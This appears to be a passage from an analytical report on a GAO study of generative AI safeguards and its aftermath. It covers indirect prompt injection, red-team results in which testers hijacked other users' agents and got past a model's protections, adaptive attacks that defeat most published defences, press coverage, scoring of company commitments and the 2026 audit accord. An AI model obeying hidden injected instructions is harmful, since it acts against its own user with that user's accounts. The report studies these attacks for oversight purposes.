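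Unlike a jailbreak, in which people attack a model they are using themselves, a prompt injection can harm an innocent user. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, an e-mail or a file. When a user asks a model to summarise the page, the model receives the page and the request together as text and cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from the attacker's. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. The 2023 edition of NIST's report already described the attack, but GAO left it out.

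The omission is more serious now that many models work as agents, which can browse the web, send e-mail or change files. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction may act on it with the user's own accounts, while a chatbot may give a misleading answer. In the government tests of 2025, researchers found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems that the company's engineers had at first thought useless to an attacker. According to CyberScoop, the researchers combined these with a known technique that corrupts the information an agent relies on, and could then take over another user's agent in 50% of attempts. An attacker could have impersonated that user on any website the user had logged into. Testers also found several prompt injections that used hidden instructions to get past Claude's protections.

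### How well the defences work

Developers told GAO that they rely mainly on red teaming and monitoring. One also blocks abusive prompts and bans the users who send them. Those steps don't stop indirect prompt injection, where instructions are hidden in material that the model retrieves, such as web pages, because the user has done nothing wrong and the prompt is harmless. GAO added three measures from NIST's 2023 edition: further training on human feedback, filtering instructions out of what users type, and using a language model to detect attacks. NIST listed these as defences against indirect prompt injection, and its filter was for retrieved material, not for what users type.

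GAO gave no success rates for these defences, and did not test safeguards itself until 2026. The closest it came was citing one developer's research paper, which described a prompt injection that worked on an earlier version of the developer's model but not on the current one. The developer had evidently dealt with that attack, but this gives little assurance against new ones.

Developers have made progress against jailbreaks. In internal and external tests, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sessions. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI security, told CyberScoop in 2025 that commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak with each release, though open-source models remained easier. Both are comparisons with other models, and an attacker still needs only one prompt that works.

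Individual defences have done badly against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. A developer's figure for the attacks it blocks is therefore weak evidence unless the testers knew how the defence worked and had time to adapt to it.

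## How the report was received and what GAO did next

Coverage of the 2024 report came mostly from the trade press, and some of it made GAO's findings sound firmer than they were.

### Press coverage

The Stack, a technology news site, wrote the day after publication that developers were "failing to adequately communicate" how limited and unreliable their models are. GAO had written only that developers "may not advertise these limitations" and instead focus on capabilities when they release new versions. The article also describes some developers as "quietly" collecting their users' data, although companies had told GAO about this. It quotes GAO's more cautious sentence about limitations a few paragraphs later.

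Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development* focuses on privacy and on the companies' secrecy about their data. That focus is justified, because GAO had first-hand evidence that companies withheld details of their training data. The article mistakenly describes Senator Peters as a member of the House of Representatives.

The audit firm BABL AI published a summary by Werner (2024), *U.S. GAO Analyzes Risks and Safeguards in Generative AI Development and Deployment*, which lists GAO's "common practices" under the heading "Best Practices". The slip is understandable because GAO's own project plan had used that phrase. But Werner also wrote that red teaming has "proven essential in mitigating risks", a claim GAO had not tested. The summary ends with an offer of the firm's audit experts to readers worried about regulation.

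*Released Government Accountability Office report on generative AI training*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of policy changes, records the report as a "design requirement" that the executive branch adopted. GAO is part of the legislative branch and its report isn't binding, so anyone who searches the database for American design requirements will find a report that doesn't impose any.

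None of the four mentions that GAO did not evaluate whether the developers' practices work, though The Stack and Biometric Update quote GAO's narrower statement that it could not evaluate how companies curate their data. None quotes a reaction from the two senators or any of the eight companies.

### The later reports

GAO published the next report in the series, *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects*, on 22 April 2025. It found that companies generally do not report how much energy and water generative AI uses, and that most estimates of its environmental effects cover only model training. GAO cited the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres accounted for about 4% of US electricity demand in 2022 and could account for 6% in 2026, but it is unclear how much of this is due to generative AI.

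GAO also described five risks to people: unsafe systems, lack of data privacy, cybersecurity concerns, unintentional bias and lack of accountability. Under accountability, it returned to the missing information about training data. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, GAO wrote that this gap makes it difficult to evaluate a model's training and hinders independent research. The companies' secrecy had also limited GAO's own study in 2024.

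Unlike its predecessor, the April report offers policy options. Policymakers could leave things as they are, encourage companies to report environmental data, or support more efficient hardware and models. To reduce the risks to people, they could encourage developers to use existing risk management frameworks, or help industry share best practices and set standards. None of the options in GAO's summary specifically mentions disclosing training data, although the frameworks could increase transparency. GAO warned that internal tests and independent reviews based on these frameworks may be insufficient, costly and slow.

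In a press release, Senator Markey's office (2025) welcomed this report and used it to promote his Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, which would have NIST develop standards for measuring and reporting AI's environmental effects. Markey said the report confirmed that AI does real harm to the climate. GAO was more cautious and called the environmental and human effects "unknown or unclear". The press release mentions the senators' 2023 letter but not the October 2024 report.

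GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, published in July 2025, covers the government's own use of the technology. Eleven agencies reported 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 in 2023, though 159 of the 282 were still in planning or development. GAO carried out this study as a performance audit. Unlike in its 2024 work on companies, it checked the agencies' lists for duplicates and gaps, confirmed with them which entries involved generative AI, and published results for named agencies.

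The table sets the senators' last six questions against the April and July reports.

| The senators' question | What GAO provided in 2025 | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| 8. How do models rely on people who label data and remove harmful output, and how can these workers be protected? | GAO's summary of the April report does not mention these workers. | Apparently not |
| 9. What harm could generative AI do to vulnerable groups, and how do providers respond? | General risks such as inaccurate information and unsafe output. The summary does not discuss children, teenagers or people with mental health conditions separately. | In part |
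| 10. What are the environmental effects? | Estimates for energy, carbon and water, with a warning that companies report few details. | Yes, as far as the data allow |
| 11. How do federal agencies research and use generative AI? | Numbers and examples of current and planned uses. | Yes, for the selected agencies |
| 12. Which frameworks guide the agencies? | Executive orders, White House budget office memoranda, and guidance from NIST and other agencies. | Yes |
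| 13. What is known about risks of injury, death or human extinction? | Unsafe systems and help for malicious users. The summary does not mention extinction. | In part |

In December 2025, GAO listed the 2024 report as related work in a short paper, *Malicious Use of Generative AI*. GAO says there that developers' incentives are "primarily focused on improving performance" rather than on security problems such as malicious use. This is relevant to the senators' third question, about commercial pressure on testing, which the 2024 report had left unanswered. But GAO cites no specific evidence for the statement, and the statement does not show that any company cut its tests short. GAO also lists as an open question how far generative AI systems follow existing guidance, and the senators had asked a similar question about developers in 2023.

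In spring 2026, GAO covertly tested four leading AI platforms. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the platforms' safeguards activated but did not stop the testers, and that the companies generally said they would keep improving safety.

### Did the companies keep their 2023 promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on whether they had kept their commitments. The signatories include Apple, which joined in July 2024. GAO did not score the eight companies in its report this way.

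The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for evidence in documents each company had published by 31 December 2024, about two months after GAO's report. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met. A zero could mean that the company had not kept the promise or had not published enough evidence of keeping it, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The commitments were also vaguely worded. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

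OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The individual company scores average 52.5%, though the published paper and its journal page give averages ranging from 52% to 54%.

The eight companies GAO interviewed average 66.7% on those individual scores, compared with 38.3% for the other eight signatories. Part of the gap may be because some signatories build few models of their own, so some commitments hardly apply to them. Even so, GAO probably heard from companies that document their safety work better than most, and its "common practices" may be less common elsewhere.

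Some of the results fit GAO's observation that developers may not advertise their models' limitations. All 16 companies had published information on what their models can do, but even OpenAI did not earn the point for reporting limitations. Several developers had told GAO that they test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but Wang and colleagues found only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose published red teaming covered every risk area in the commitments.

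The companies scored particularly badly on protecting model weights, the subject of the senators' unanswered question about theft. Eleven of the 16 scored 0%, including Meta, Nvidia and Stability AI, and the best score was 66.7%. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk to their security.

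Wang and colleagues concluded that the 2023 commitments had a basic design flaw, because nobody had set up a way to monitor whether companies kept them. They recommended that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them, be tailored to the companies that sign, and let the public check the results. Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing.

### The outside auditors promised in 2026

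On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a new set of voluntary promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). GAO had interviewed five of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI). The sixth was SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the chief executives agreed on the accord, but their companies did not sign it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The table shows how GAO's eight companies scored on the 2023 promises and whether they signed the new ones.

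| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Signed the 2026 accord? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Yes |
| Google | 76.7% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | No |
| Amazon | 66.7% | No |
| Meta | 66.7% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | Yes |
| Stability AI | 36.7% | No |

The accord has four layers, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also ensure that its models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and a board committee receives the reports.

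The auditors' task is therefore to examine each company's own controls, which is narrower than certifying that a model is safe. It also leaves out much of what GAO covered in 2024, since the risks named in the accord do not include copyright, personal information in training data, or false and biased answers. The White House later described the task more broadly, saying on 3 December that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The accord's narrower wording is probably the better guide, because the companies signed it.

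Mascellino's account of the accord doesn't mention a required audit method. The auditors could try to break the controls themselves, or they could read the company's test results and confirm that it followed its own procedures. The second approach would reveal little about attackers who adapt to a defence.

The companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

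Trump called the accord "morally binding". Associated Press reporters Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. His colleague Shri Narayanan was more positive and said the accord aims to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

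An outside auditor is still an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no such check. But the auditors will report to each company's board, and neither the accord's four layers nor the December deadlines include publishing their findings. GAO could ask to see the audit reports for a future study, but it would generally need the companies' agreement.
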